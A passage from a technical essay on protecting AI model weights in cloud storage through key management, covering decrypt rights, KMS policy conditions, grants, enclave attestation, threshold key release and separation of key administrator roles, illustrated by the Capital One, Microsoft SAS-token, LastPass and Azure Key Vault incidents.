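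| Other shared file systems, typically | The file service | When the service needs the key | File permissions |
| Any storage, client-side encryption | The program that decrypts the file | Each time it needs the data key | Decrypt right and possession of a copy |

Decrypt rights therefore decide who can read a checkpoint in two rows of the table, S3 with the developer's own key and client-side encryption with a KMS. Both are normal and well supported, but a developer has to choose them. Turning on "customer-managed keys" in a cloud console doesn't have the same effect everywhere.

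### How many identities can decrypt

Even in those two arrangements, a short list of identities can be misleading. In the example, the training job, evaluation job and inference server all have to read checkpoints, so the policy must name all three. The checkpoint writer may be a fourth, since S3 requires a decrypt right for multipart uploads.

But the inference identity alone runs on at least 100 machines, one or more for each replica, and an intruder who breaks into any one of them can act under that identity. The people who can use a decrypt right are harder to count. Anyone who can start an evaluation job with their own code can make the job copy the weights somewhere else, and the KMS will record a legitimate request from the evaluation identity. If many researchers can submit such jobs, they all in effect have a decrypt right, although the policy doesn't list them.

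The developer needs to limit how many people and machines can act under an identity with a decrypt right. It also needs to limit how many people can edit the key policy, because they can give themselves that right. Restricting the policy to three identities is a start, but the developer still knows fairly little about who can decrypt the checkpoints until it knows who can run code under those identities.

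### Capital One, 2019

The three past breaches below allow a rough test of the argument. They concern personal data and office files rather than model weights, but the access controls are of the same kind. The recent cases at AI companies mentioned earlier include no known theft of weights either.

In March 2019 an intruder copied credit card applications from the US bank Capital One. The data covered about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) describes three commands that the intruder ran through a misconfigured firewall. The first obtained the credentials of a machine identity whose name contained "WAF-Role" (WAF stands for web application firewall). The second listed more than 700 of the bank's storage folders. The third copied files from the folders that this identity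 had permission to read.

The files were encrypted, but the intruder could still read them. Capital One (2019) said in its public statement that it encrypts data as a standard and that "the unauthorized access also enabled the decrypting of data", but it didn't explain how. The storage service may have decrypted the files for any identity with a storage permission, with no separate check on decryption. Or the stolen identity may have had its own decrypt right, even though it belonged to a firewall that had no obvious need to read credit card applications. In either case, the intruder didn't have to attack the keys.

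The same breach also provides the best evidence for the chokepoint argument. Capital One had replaced some especially sensitive fields, such as Social Security numbers, with generated substitutes called tokens. Turning a token back into the real number required a different method and different keys. The intruder copied the tokenised fields along with everything else, but according to the bank they remained protected, and more than 99% of Social Security numbers were not compromised. About 140,000 were, presumably because they appeared in places that the bank hadn't tokenised. The intruder's storage permissions covered all of the copied data, but the intruder could read only the data whose keys the stolen identity could use.

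For the example model, this suggests keeping the decrypt right for weights away from general-purpose identities such as firewalls, web servers and monitoring tools. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleges that the intruder used stolen credentials in this way to copy data from more than 30 organisations, so the problem was not limited to one bank. The requests came with valid credentials, so a KMS would have been no better at detecting the intruder than the storage service was. It could have refused the requests only if the stolen identity had no decrypt right.

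### Microsoft's exposed storage account, 2023

Microsoft's AI researchers published a link that let anyone download open-source image recognition models. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed piece of text that gives its holder access to Azure storage. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the security company Wiz, reports that this token opened the entire storage account. The account also held 38 TB of private data, equal in size to 19 copies of the example model's weights. The data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

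The link appeared on GitHub in July 2020. In October 2021, Microsoft's researchers extended the token's validity to 2051. Wiz reported the link in June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later. Microsoft (2023) said that no customer data was exposed and that its own scanning system had detected the link but wrongly marked it as a false alarm.

Azure encrypts all stored data by default with keys that Microsoft manages, and decrypts it for anyone with a valid storage permission. Neither company said which encryption settings the account used, but a customer-managed key would almost certainly not have helped. The KMS would have checked only the storage account's own identity, so even if the key policy authorised no other identity, the link would still have worked for anyone who found it.

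Such a token is hard to control in other ways too. Wiz explains that a user creates this type of token on their own computer, so Azure has no record of its existence, and an administrator who inspects the account will think it is private. To revoke one token, the administrator has to replace the signing key, which invalidates every other token signed with it. (This signing key is separate from the account encryption key.)

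S3 has a similar feature, the presigned link, and S3's KMS check only partly solves the problem. A presigned link works with the permissions of the identity that created it, including the right to decrypt. A careless evaluation engineer could therefore publish a working link to a KMS-encrypted checkpoint. The damage would be smaller, since each link covers one object and lasts at most seven days. With client-side encryption, a leaked link on either service would have delivered only ciphertext.

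The token also allowed its holder to overwrite files, which requiring a decrypt right would not have prevented. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have planted malicious code in the published models, because their file format can run code when a program loads the file. The storage service would have encrypted the altered files like any others and later decrypted them for the victims.

### LastPass, 2022

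At the password manager company LastPass, the attacker did have to go after the keys. According to Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), the attacker compromised an employee's laptop in August 2022, reached the development environment and took encrypted company credentials. Once decrypted, these would open a database of customer backups. LastPass believed the keys were safe because they were in the password vaults of four senior employees, outside the area the attacker had reached.

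The attacker then broke into the personal computer of one of the four engineers through a known flaw in third-party streaming software and installed a keylogger. This gave him the engineer's master password, and he got past the second login factor with a cookie from a trusted device. The engineer had linked his personal and business vaults, so the same password opened both. The business vault contained an access key for AWS and the decryption key for the backups.

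Alberta's privacy regulator, the OIPC, quotes LastPass as saying that the attacker copied five parts of a database between 8 and 22 September. My TechDecisions reports that investigators had trouble telling the attacker's activity from legitimate use because he was using valid credentials. The ICO fined LastPass £1.2 million for letting senior employees open their business vaults on personal devices and link them to their personal vaults, according to its *Penalty Notice* (2025).

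The case supports the idea that encryption moves the attack to the keys. The attacker could not use the encrypted credentials, so he targeted someone who could decrypt them. LastPass, quoted by Computer Weekly, said he chose an engineer with decryption keys because its production data centres were secure. The case also shows that restricting access to a few people gives little protection by itself, since LastPass had limited access to four people and the attacker needed to compromise only one of them. A small group of key holders is easier to protect than a large one, but its members become more attractive targets, at home as well as at work.

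The LastPass engineer's vault, however, contained the key itself rather than permission to use a key held in a KMS. This is consistent with S3's option for customer-supplied keys, and the wiki article *2022 LastPass data breach*, citing the ICO's notice, reports that LastPass used that option. With a KMS, the attacker would have stolen permission to request decryption, which LastPass could have withdrawn once someone noticed the theft. But the attacker had two weeks to copy the data, and a 2 TB checkpoint can be copied in half an hour on a fast connection.

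A second layer of encryption was more effective. LastPass customers use client-side encryption, which encrypts their vaults on their own devices with keys that the company never has, and the ICO found no evidence that the attacker had decrypted the passwords in them. The weakness is that these keys are derived from passwords that people choose. LastPass ran each master password through 100,100 rounds of hashing by default to slow down guessing, but anyone with a stolen vault can still try likely passwords indefinitely. A checkpoint's data key is random, so it can't be guessed this way.

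### Plain weights in the reader's memory

Decrypt rights do not protect the copy of a model that an authorised reader has already loaded, which is the main objection to calling them the chokepoint. An intruder with sufficient control of an inference server can copy the plain weights from its memory without calling the KMS. If each of the 100 replicas in the example restarts once a week, the KMS is involved briefly 100 times a week, while the replicas together hold the unencrypted weights for 16,800 hours.

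An authorised program can also save the decrypted weights in another format or on another drive, and the new file is encrypted only if someone has arranged for it. The KMS has little way to distinguish an evaluation engineer who copies a checkpoint to a local disk for convenience from a thief who copies it.

The usual reply is that the gate limits who can obtain plain weights. Of the 40 identities with access to the example company's bucket, 37 can't use that access to get them. Someone who steals a storage administrator's password or a backup tool's credentials still has to go through one of a small number of systems, which the developer can watch closely and isolate from the internet. The policy can also require attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code a machine is running, before the KMS releases a key.

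This reply is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the original argument. Thieves who start from storage must obtain the decrypt right, but those who start from an inference server need not, so the relevant defences against them are on the server and its network connections. The gate's value therefore depends on where attacks begin. Capital One's intruder and anyone who found Microsoft's link came in through storage permissions, where a well-placed check on the reader could have stopped them, while LastPass's attacker went after a key holder.

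If an inference server's identity still has its decrypt right, an intruder on the server can also download the checkpoint as a set of files. This is easier than taking the weights from memory, where they are spread over several accelerators in whatever arrangement the inference program uses, and the intruder would have to collect and reassemble them. The intruder can also download every other checkpoint encrypted under the same key, including those of unreleased models.

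The choice of keys matters even after the weights are in memory. If the developer uses one master key for all its models, a break-in at any inference server puts all of them at risk. If each model has its own key and each server can use only the key it needs, the intruder gets only the model that the server was already running. A company that serves last year's model while it trains a much better one would then lose only the old model.

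## Limiting a decrypt right to one workload

Besides giving each model its own master key, a developer can narrow a decrypt right by attaching conditions to it. An inference server needs to read only one set of files, under one identity, by one route and for a limited period, and the KMS can refuse any request outside those limits. An intruder who takes over the server can still make requests within them. AWS documents a tool for each of the four limits.

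### Identity, files, route and period

A key policy limits who can decrypt by naming the account the inference server runs under. This keeps out the example company's backup tools and storage administrators, but the server can still read everything the key protects.

To limit the files, the developer uses the encryption context, the labels that the KMS binds to a wrapped data key. AWS's *Least-privilege permissions* describes conditions on these labels as the most effective way to narrow a right. Suppose the writer wrapped a data key with the labels A, and a caller who wants it unwrapped supplies the labels A′. The KMS returns the data key only if

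- the policy allows A′, and
- A′ = A, since otherwise the AES-GCM tag check fails.

An intruder on the inference server can't use its decrypt right to decrypt an unreleased model. The policy denies any request with that model's labels, and if the intruder substitutes the released model's labels, decryption fails because the authentication tag doesn't match.

This restriction works only if the program that writes a checkpoint labels it correctly. If it labels an unreleased model as released, every inference server can read the model. In S3 the label is the file's address, so a program that can read the unreleased weights and write to the released folder can also expose them by copying them there. With bucket-level keys, the label covers the whole bucket, so the developer needs a separate bucket for each model. AWS re:Post advises customers to update their policies before they turn on bucket-level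 keys.

Conditions on labels are also easy to get wrong. AWS admits that examples in earlier versions of its documentation used an unsuitable operator, ForAllValues. A policy that uses this operator also accepts requests whose labels the policy doesn't mention, so it can allow access to checkpoints it was meant to exclude. AWS now rejects new policies with this mistake and asks customers to review their old ones.

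The route condition, kms:ViaService, accepts only requests that a named service, such as S3, makes on the caller's behalf. It does not work with client-side encryption, where the server calls the KMS directly. The developer can instead require calls to come from the company's private network. AWS warns that a network condition may accidentally block AWS services that use the key on the customer's behalf.

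The policy can include a date to limit when the workload may decrypt. AWS gives the example of a statement that takes effect only after a certain day, and a developer can set an end date in the same way.

### A policy for one released model

Suppose the example company has released its model as "model-a". The 512 weight files are in one S3 folder, encrypted under the company's own KMS key without bucket-level keys. This statement in the key policy lets the inference servers read them until the end of March 2027:

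```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/inference-server"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"kms:ViaService": "s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com"},
    "StringLike": {"kms:EncryptionContext:aws:s3:arn": "arn:aws:s3:::example-weights/model-a/*"},
    "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2027-04-01T00:00:00Z"}
  }
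}
```

The "Effect" line makes the statement a permission, and the asterisk under "Resource" stands for the key the policy is attached to. The other lines limit that permission.

| Line | Requests that fall outside it |
|---|---|
| Principal | Those from any other identity, such as a backup tool |
| Action | Anything except decryption, such as editing the policy or creating a grant |
| kms:ViaService | Direct calls to the KMS, for example to unwrap the key of a file encrypted client-side |
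| aws:s3:arn | Those for files outside the model-a folder, including the 1,440 training checkpoints |
| aws:CurrentTime | Those made on or after 1 April 2027 |

The KMS refuses requests by default, and the Allow statement above makes a small exception. It doesn't block anything, so another rule may still grant broader access. According to AWS, the default policy it writes for customers who supply none gives the whole account full access to the key, including decryption. Adding the statement to that policy therefore does very little to limit who can decrypt.

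AWS suggests excluding decryption from the broad default statement. The developer would also need to exclude grant creation and re-encryption, which can move a wrapped data key to a master key with looser rules. A Deny statement is firmer because it overrides every Allow and every grant on the key. For example, the policy could deny the inference server any decryption outside the model-a folder.

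Even with all these conditions, a thief can use the server's stolen credentials from his own computer. When he requests the files from S3, S3 calls the KMS as usual, and the request meets every condition. The developer can prevent this by adding a rule to the storage bucket that accepts requests only from the company's network.

### Grants for evaluation jobs

An end date suits a model with a planned retirement, but nobody knows exactly when an evaluation job will finish. A grant fits such jobs better, because customers can create, use and delete one without changing any policy, as AWS explains. In AWS's *Creating grants*, a single command creates a grant that names one identity, permits only decryption and requires a certain label. For the example model, the scheduler that starts evaluation jobs could work as follows:

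1. It creates a grant that lets the evaluation job decrypt one checkpoint.
2. The job has the KMS unwrap the data key and loads the weights.
3. The scheduler retires the grant, which deletes it.

The scheduler can take the third step as soon as the weights are in memory, since the job no longer needs the KMS. If all evaluation jobs run under the same identity, the grant can be limited to a single login session so that the other jobs can't use the grant.

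The benefit depends on how often the company evaluates its model. If it tests all 48 checkpoints it saves each day and each grant lasts two hours, about four grants are active at any time. An intruder who controls the evaluation jobs can then decrypt only those four of the month's 1,440 checkpoints, but a thief needs only one. If the company instead tests one checkpoint a day and retires the grant after loading, the intruder has only a few minutes a day to decrypt anything.

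A grant has no expiry date, according to Barking Iguana's *KMS Grants for Per-Execution Decrypt*, a practitioner's blog post. The developer's software has to enforce the time limit, and if the scheduler crashes before it retires the grant, the grant remains until someone deletes it. The post recommends cleaning up leftover grants regularly. AWS allows 50,000 grants per key by default, so a scheduler that created 48 a day and never retired any would run for almost three years before it reached the limit and the mistake became obvious.

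An administrator can also revoke a grant. AWS's *Retiring and revoking grants* says that revoking a grant does nearly the same thing as retiring it, and that the main difference is who may do each.

The right to create grants is dangerous because, as Barking Iguana explains, an identity that gets this right from a policy can grant operations that it may not perform itself. An intruder who takes over the scheduler could therefore give a decrypt right to any identity they control, even though the scheduler has no such right. The developer can reduce this risk by allowing the scheduler to create grants only for decryption, only for the evaluation identity and only with a label requirement.

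### How Amazon Bedrock checks who may use a model

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, uses decrypt rights to decide who may use a model, without giving anyone the weights. Customers can fine-tune one of Bedrock's models on their own data, and AWS stores the result as a "custom model". AWS encrypts it with keys of its own unless the customer chooses a KMS key. With the customer's key, the procedure in AWS's *Encryption of custom models* is roughly this:

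1. Bedrock creates a long-lived grant for itself on the customer's key. This lets it wrap and unwrap the data keys for the model's files.
2. It has the KMS generate a small piece of ciphertext under the same key and stores this beside the model.
3. When someone wants to use the model, Bedrock has the KMS decrypt the small ciphertext with that caller's permissions.
4. If this works, Bedrock lets the caller use the model. It reads the files under its own grant.

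Bedrock also creates short-lived grants for single operations, such as copying a model, and retires each one when the operation ends. The long-lived grant lasts until the customer deletes the model. If the customer revokes that grant earlier, Bedrock can no longer decrypt the files.

Bedrock decrypts the files under its own identity, as Google Cloud Storage and Azure Storage do. The small ciphertext adds a check on the individual reader, which those two services lack. In AWS's sample policies, a role that creates models needs four permissions on the key, but a role that only uses them needs just the decrypt right. AWS recommends a condition that limits this right to requests made through Bedrock. Without it, the role could also decrypt other data under that key, such as a checkpoint the customer had encrypted client-side.

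Bedrock's software has to turn away callers who fail the check, because decrypting the small ciphertext doesn't unlock the weights. A bug that skipped this step would let those callers use the model. With client-side encryption, a caller who fails the KMS check has no data key, even if the storage service has a bug. But a program that passes the check then receives the key to the weights, whereas a caller who passes on Bedrock receives only the model's output.

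### Releasing keys only to attested code

An intruder who controls the inference server can meet all the conditions described so far, because they apply to the request and not to the software that makes it. Attestation adds a condition on that software.

The code runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The hardware isolates this part of the machine, so that even the operating system outside it can't read its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an enclave obtains a data key from a KMS, and AWS's version follows the same pattern:

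1. The developer builds a fixed image of the inference software and computes its measurement, a hash (a short fingerprint) that changes if anything in the image changes. The developer writes this value into the key policy.
2. When the enclave starts, it creates a key pair and requests an attestation document. This statement, which the hardware signs, contains the measurement of the running image and the enclave's public key.
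3. The enclave sends the document and the wrapped data key to the KMS.
4. The KMS verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the value in the policy.
5. If they match, the KMS unwraps the data key D and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key.

With pub and priv for the enclave's public and private keys, the last step produces the response R, which only the enclave can open:

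R = E(pub, D)

D = E⁻¹(priv, R)

The enclave has no network connection of its own, so its traffic passes through programs on the host. An intruder who controls the host can copy R but can't decrypt it. AWS says that its KMS leaves the plaintext key field empty in such a response.

The policy can require a match on the whole image or on one part of it, such as the kernel (the core of the operating system). AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* gives examples of both. Nitro Enclaves is AWS's product for isolating part of a rented server. A request without a valid attestation document doesn't meet the condition, so a thief can't use the machine identity's credentials from his own computer.

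For the example policy, the developer has to replace the kms:ViaService line with one that contains the measurement, and encrypt the weights client-side. With server-side encryption, S3 calls the KMS without an attestation document from the inference server, so the KMS would refuse every download. Client-side encryption also lets the developer choose more readable labels than a file address.

A model with a trillion parameters needs accelerators as well as an isolated processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include them. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, can attest to their own state and decrypt data inside the chip. Otherwise, the developer can extend the enclave to the accelerator, for instance by treating the whole virtual machine as the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this exposes more software to attack, because the enclave then includes the operating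 system and its services.

In September 2025, AWS announced that customers could attest whole virtual machines and make KMS access depend on the result (AWS, 2025). This includes machines with GPUs and other AI accelerators, according to DEV Community's *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing*, a summary of a talk by AWS staff. The measurement covers the applications, the code and the boot process. But customers must build a safe image themselves, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*. An image that lets administrators log in and read memory will still match its own measurement.

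### Google's and Microsoft's versions

Google and Microsoft offer similar controls that differ in where the check takes place and what the enclave receives. In Google's Confidential Space, an attestation service examines the machine and issues a signed token. The developer's access rules accept the token only if it identifies an approved program image, and the program then acts under an identity that has a decrypt right. The KMS checks this identity like any other, because the token check has already tied it to the code.

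Azure's secure key release attaches the condition to the key. The enclave presents a token from Microsoft's attestation service, and if the token satisfies the key's release policy, the key vault sends the key, encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt it. If this is a master key, the enclave can unwrap every data key under it without contacting the vault again, as in CryptoTensors. A separate master key for each model is therefore more important on Azure than on AWS, where the master key stays in KMS.

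### What the developer still has to trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe provisioning, their term for preparing a model for such a system. The developer encrypts the weights and can then keep them in ordinary cloud storage. The enclave program is a general loader that contains no secrets, since anyone with the image could extract them. The same program can load many models and may seldom need to change, which helps because every change produces a new measurement.

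If training took place outside an enclave, the paper recommends destroying the unencrypted weights after provisioning, because they would be easier to steal than the protected copy. It also compares three places for the KMS.

| Where the KMS runs | Main advantage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's KMS, in the developer's account | It may already support attestation | The provider, or an intruder in the developer's account, can bypass or change the policy |
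| A KMS on the developer's own machine | An intruder in the cloud account can't edit the policy | The developer may make mistakes in protecting keys or checking attestation documents, and the link to the enclave needs protection |
| A KMS inside the enclave | The key never leaves the enclave | The same engineering mistakes, and some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key |

The paper calls the cloud provider's KMS the most convenient option, and most of the AWS features above depend on it. But one purpose of confidential computing is to avoid trusting the provider, and using the provider's KMS means trusting it again. According to the paper, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require a KMS inside the enclave.

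For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server has to load the weights. This would be awkward for the example model, because if each of its 100 replicas restarts once a week, the company needs the KMS about every 100 minutes. The approach would work better for a model that the company loads only for occasional tests.

In all three arrangements, the developer has to trust the hardware that signs the attestation documents and the process that builds the enclave program. An attacker could insert malicious code during the build, before anyone measures the program. The developer would then copy the malicious program's measurement into the policy, and that program would pass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which two parties build the program separately from the same source code and compare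 the results. This exposes tampering in one party's build environment, but not a backdoor in the shared source code.

### Training jobs and shared control of the key

Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that enclaves are harder to use for training than for inference. One likely reason is that researchers often change training code, and someone would have to approve a new measurement after each change. A training run also spreads over thousands of accelerators, and the connections between them would need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude both training and these connections from their design.

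A developer who introduces attestation will probably start with inference servers, while training and evaluation jobs keep an ordinary decrypt right. This protects the released copy of the weights but not the last training checkpoint, which may contain the same weights. A thief could avoid the enclave and steal that checkpoint through an evaluation job. To benefit fully from attestation, the developer would have to delete the training checkpoints after release or move them to a master key that very few jobs can use.

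Threshold key release addresses a different weakness, the reliance on a single KMS. It divides a key among n parties so that any k of them can restore it. In the classic method, the developer hides the key D in a polynomial with random coefficients,

f(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

and gives party number i the value f(i). Any k values determine the polynomial and therefore D = f(0), while k − 1 values reveal nothing about it. (The arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers, not ordinary fractions.) Each party can check the enclave's attestation before it sends its value. EigenAI, a 2026 design for verifiable AI inference, uses threshold release.

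With five parties and a threshold of three, an attacker has to compromise three of them, and the model stays available if two are offline. This is an improvement over one cloud account whose administrator can change the policy. But if all five parties use the same software to check attestation, one bug may defeat the check at all five. Once the enclave has assembled the key, the weights are as exposed to a flaw in the enclave program as with a single KMS.

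### When the approved code has a flaw

A bug in the code that reads users' input could let an outsider run commands inside the enclave by sending the inference program a specially written request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list bugs of this kind among the risks. Attestation doesn't prevent the attack, because the bug was already in the program when the developer measured it, so the measurement matches the policy. The KMS releases the data key, the enclave loads the weights, and the outsider copies them.

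The measurement also stays the same after the break-in. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that it reflects a virtual machine's state at boot, and that later changes affect it only if they survive a restart. An intruder with full control of such a machine could probably request a new attestation document containing his own public key. The KMS would then release every data key that the policy allows for that program. The labels in the policy still help, because they can limit him to the model the server was already running.

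Attestation does help against several attacks that the earlier conditions miss.

| What the attacker has | Limits on identity, files, route and period | The same limits with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage permission only | Blocked | Blocked |
| The inference server's credentials, used elsewhere | Blocked only by a network rule | Blocked |
| The ability to install altered inference software | Not blocked | Blocked, unless someone approves the new measurement |
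| A way to exploit the approved software | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| The right to edit the key policy | Not blocked | Not blocked |

The third row is probably the most valuable for an AI developer, since many engineers may be able to install software on inference servers. With attestation, they can't add a few lines of code to save the weights somewhere else without making a change that others can review. Attestation also makes an audit of the program more useful, because the KMS releases keys only to the version that the auditors examined.

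After someone discovers the flaw, the developer can release a corrected program and remove the old measurement from the policy. The KMS then refuses the flawed version wherever it runs. If the policy still accepts the old measurement, an attacker can deliberately start the flawed version and exploit it to decrypt the weights, even after the developer has replaced the program on all 100 replicas. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. A developer may want to keep the old measurement for a while so that the servers can return to the previous version if the new one fails, but has to give up that option when the previous version can leak weights.

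Until the developer learns of the flaw, other defences have to limit the damage. An inference server mainly sends out text, so a network device could cap its outgoing traffic at, say, 1 megabyte per second. Copying the 2 TB of weights from one server would then take 23 days instead of 27 minutes. But all 100 replicas run the same flawed program, and an attacker who copied a different part of the model from each could finish in under six hours. The developer would therefore need to cap the replicas' combined outgoing traffic as well.

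## Separating key administrators from key users

Anyone who can edit a key policy can delete all the conditions in it, including any attestation requirement. The usual safeguard is to assign key management and key use to different people. A key administrator may change a master key's policy or state but isn't meant to decrypt with it. A key user may encrypt or decrypt with the key but can't change its policy.

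### What each role may do

When a customer creates a key in AWS's web console, the console asks who should have each role and writes the matching policy statements. AWS's *Default key policy* lists the permissions:

| | Key administrator | Key user |
|---|---|---|
| Using the key | None | Encrypt, decrypt, re-encrypt, request data keys |
| Deciding who has access | Replace the key policy, create and revoke grants, edit tags | Create and revoke grants only for AWS services that act on the user's behalf |
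| Switching the key off and on | Yes | No |
| Deleting the key | Schedule and cancel deletion, unless the customer unticks this option | No |

Tags are in the second row because a policy can make access depend on them. The administrator's statement also uses wildcards such as `kms:Put*`, so administrators automatically get permission for any matching operation that AWS adds later.

In the example company, a few security engineers could be the key administrators. The key users would be the training job, the evaluation job and the inference server. No person has to be a key user, because programs load the weights.

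### AWS's exercise with three roles

AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* is a practical exercise that adds a third role, the administrator of the storage bucket:

- The bucket administrator may do anything in S3 except read, write or delete the files in the protected bucket.
- The key administrator may do anything in the KMS except encrypt, decrypt, re-encrypt or request data keys.
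- The authorised user is the machine identity of a rented server. It may read, write and delete files in one bucket and use one key, but can't manage either.

The bucket's policy rejects any upload that isn't encrypted under the chosen key. A person following the exercise uploads an encrypted file from the server, tries to upload an unencrypted one, which is rejected, and then downloads the first file. They then log in as the key administrator and remove the server from the list of key users. Uploads and downloads from the server now fail, even though the storage permissions haven't changed.

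According to AWS, this arrangement protects the data when one of the two teams makes a configuration error. The published policies contain such an error. The rule that should keep the bucket administrator away from the files names only the bucket, but S3 checks these permissions against each file's address, so the rule needs "/*" after the bucket's name. Without it, the rule has no effect, and the bucket administrator may still request any file. S3 refuses the download because this role has no decrypt right, but it allows deletion, which doesn't involve the KMS.

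With that rule corrected, the three roles could do the following to the example model's checkpoints.

| Who acts | Can they read the weights? | What else they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket administrator | No | Open the bucket to others, who still can't decrypt; set an expiry rule that deletes the files |
| Key administrator | No | Cut off every reader; disable or delete the key |
| Authorised user | Yes | Overwrite or delete files; copy the plain weights elsewhere |
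| Bucket and key administrators | Yes, by admitting an outside account of their own to both the bucket and the key | Everything in the first two rows |
| Bucket administrator and authorised user | Yes | Drop the encryption rule and leave readable copies for outsiders |
| Key administrator and authorised user | Yes | Copy the weights, then destroy the key so that the company can't read its own files |

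The two administrators can read the weights if they work together, even though neither starts with permission to decrypt them. A person who can log in to both roles can do the same alone.

The exercise also relies on a fourth identity, which creates the roles and has broad rights over users, keys and servers. This identity could start a server under the authorised user's role, log in and read everything. The exercise is good evidence that storage permissions and decrypt rights work independently, but AWS doesn't test what happens when an administrator tries to get around the controls.

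### How administrators can grant themselves access

The main objection to separating the roles is that anyone who can replace a key policy can give themselves permission to decrypt. AWS warns about this in its documentation and notes that an administrator can also do it by creating a grant.

In the exercise, an explicit denial on the key administrator's role blocks decryption, overriding any permission in the key policy. But the administrator can still add a different identity to the policy, and an engineer who manages keys and is also allowed to submit evaluation jobs already has such an identity available.

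On S3 with the developer's own key, the identities that can read the weights were S ∩ K, those with both a storage permission and a decrypt right. Let P be the identities that can change the key policy, and assume that no denial stops them from decrypting. Each of them can join K at any time, so the identities that can read the weights, at once or after one policy change, are

S ∩ (K ∪ P)

Suppose 3 identities in the example company have a decrypt right, and 5 others are administrators who can replace the key policy. If 2 of those administrators can also read the storage bucket, 5 identities can get the weights, and a review that lists only the current key users misses the 2 administrators. The other 3 administrators can't read the bucket, but they could give a decrypt right to an accomplice who can.

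Separating the roles still has some value. An intruder who takes over an inference server can't change the policy, and an administrator has to make a visible change to the policy before reading anything. But the protection depends on how well policy changes are controlled.

### The default key policy statement

If a customer creates a key through the API without supplying a policy, AWS writes one with a single statement that permits the whole account to perform every KMS operation on the key. The console's longer default policy begins with the same statement. This statement lets the access policies that administrators attach to identities grant decrypt rights, but doesn't grant those rights to any role directly. Anyone allowed to write those access policies can therefore grant a decrypt right without changing the key policy, and an identity that already has full KMS access can decrypt immediately.

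The AWS exercise creates its key in the console and leaves this statement in place. AWS says that no other identity will be able to use the bucket, but this is true only until someone in the account attaches a suitable access policy to another identity.

If the developer removes the statement, ordinary access policies can still deny use of the key but can no longer allow it. The developer then has to name every key user in the key policy or give that user a grant. The account's administrators also lose their means of regaining access to the key because, according to AWS, even the root user, the identity that owns the account, starts without any permission on a key. If the policy names only one user and someone deletes that user, no one can manage the key and the developer has to contact AWS Support.

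The narrower default statement described earlier, which omits decryption, grant creation and re-encryption, is a compromise. An account administrator who wants to read the weights must first change the key policy, and an alarm can detect that change. With the full default statement, the administrator would change an access policy instead, which would not trigger the alarm.

Neither version stops an account administrator who controls who can log in to the key administrator's role. Stopping such an administrator requires a boundary outside the account.

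### Google's administrator and decrypter roles

Google Cloud offers ready-made roles for the two jobs. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service roles and permissions*, the Encrypter/Decrypter role lets its holder use a key but not change it. The Cloud KMS Admin role doesn't allow direct decryption, but it does allow decryption through other Google Cloud services. It also lets an administrator set a key's access policy and so grant decryption rights, as an AWS administrator can.

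Some of Google's broader roles undermine the separation. A project's Owner has both key administrator and key user permissions. The predefined Data Scientist role includes permission to decrypt directly, and an AI company could easily give that role to many people without thinking of them as key users.

A scanner can find identities that hold both roles. Google Cloud's *Separation of duties* describes one in Security Command Center, and *Ensure That Separation of Duties Is Enforced While Assigning KMS Related Roles*, from the security vendor Tenable, describes a similar check. These checks don't flag an administrator who could take the decrypter role but hasn't yet done so.

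When Google Cloud Storage encrypts the files, key administrators gain little by granting themselves decrypt rights, because the KMS doesn't check whether the reader has those rights. People who can grant storage permissions pose a greater risk there. Key administrators' ability to grant themselves decrypt rights matters more on S3 and with client-side encryption.

### The Azure Key Vault case

Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for keys, passwords and certificates, has a role called Key Vault Contributor. Microsoft's documentation used to say that the role lets you manage vaults but "does not allow you to access secrets, keys, or certificates".

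Datadog's *Escalating privileges to read secrets with Azure Key Vault access policies* (2024) showed that a user with the Contributor role could gain access to a vault's secrets under one of the service's two permission models. In that model, a list attached to the vault, called an access policy, specifies who may use its contents. Datadog's researchers gave a test user the Contributor role and confirmed that the user could read nothing in the vault. The user then added itself to the access policy with full permissions and read a secret.

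Datadog reported this to Microsoft on 25 October 2024. Microsoft added a warning to its documentation six days later and closed the case on 11 November, saying the behaviour "is not a vulnerability" because contributors can manage access policies.

Microsoft was right that the software worked as designed, but customers who relied on the earlier documentation may have given the role to people they didn't want to trust with their keys. Datadog gives the example of a systems administrator who falls for a phishing link and an attacker who then uses the role to open a vault.

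Microsoft now recommends the other model, role-based access control, in which only Owners and User Access Administrators can manage permissions. It also offers a narrower role that can assign only certain vault roles. Contributors can't manage permissions under this model, but an Owner can still grant themselves access.

An attacker with access to a vault's keys could unwrap the data keys of checkpoints that a developer had encrypted client-side. If Azure Storage had encrypted the checkpoints instead, the key alone wouldn't give the attacker any files. But Datadog notes that vaults commonly hold SAS tokens, the kind of credential involved in Microsoft's 2023 exposure, and an attacker with one could have Azure Storage decrypt the weights.

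### Remedies for self-granting

A developer can keep its master keys in a separate account that the administrators of the checkpoint storage can't enter. AWS's *Change a key policy* says that nobody can edit a key's policy from a different account, which rules out even the root user of the account that holds the data. Google Cloud's equivalent is a dedicated project for keys, run by a security team that has no access to the projects with the data. Google warns that this takes a lot of setup and can delay developers if it isn't well automated.

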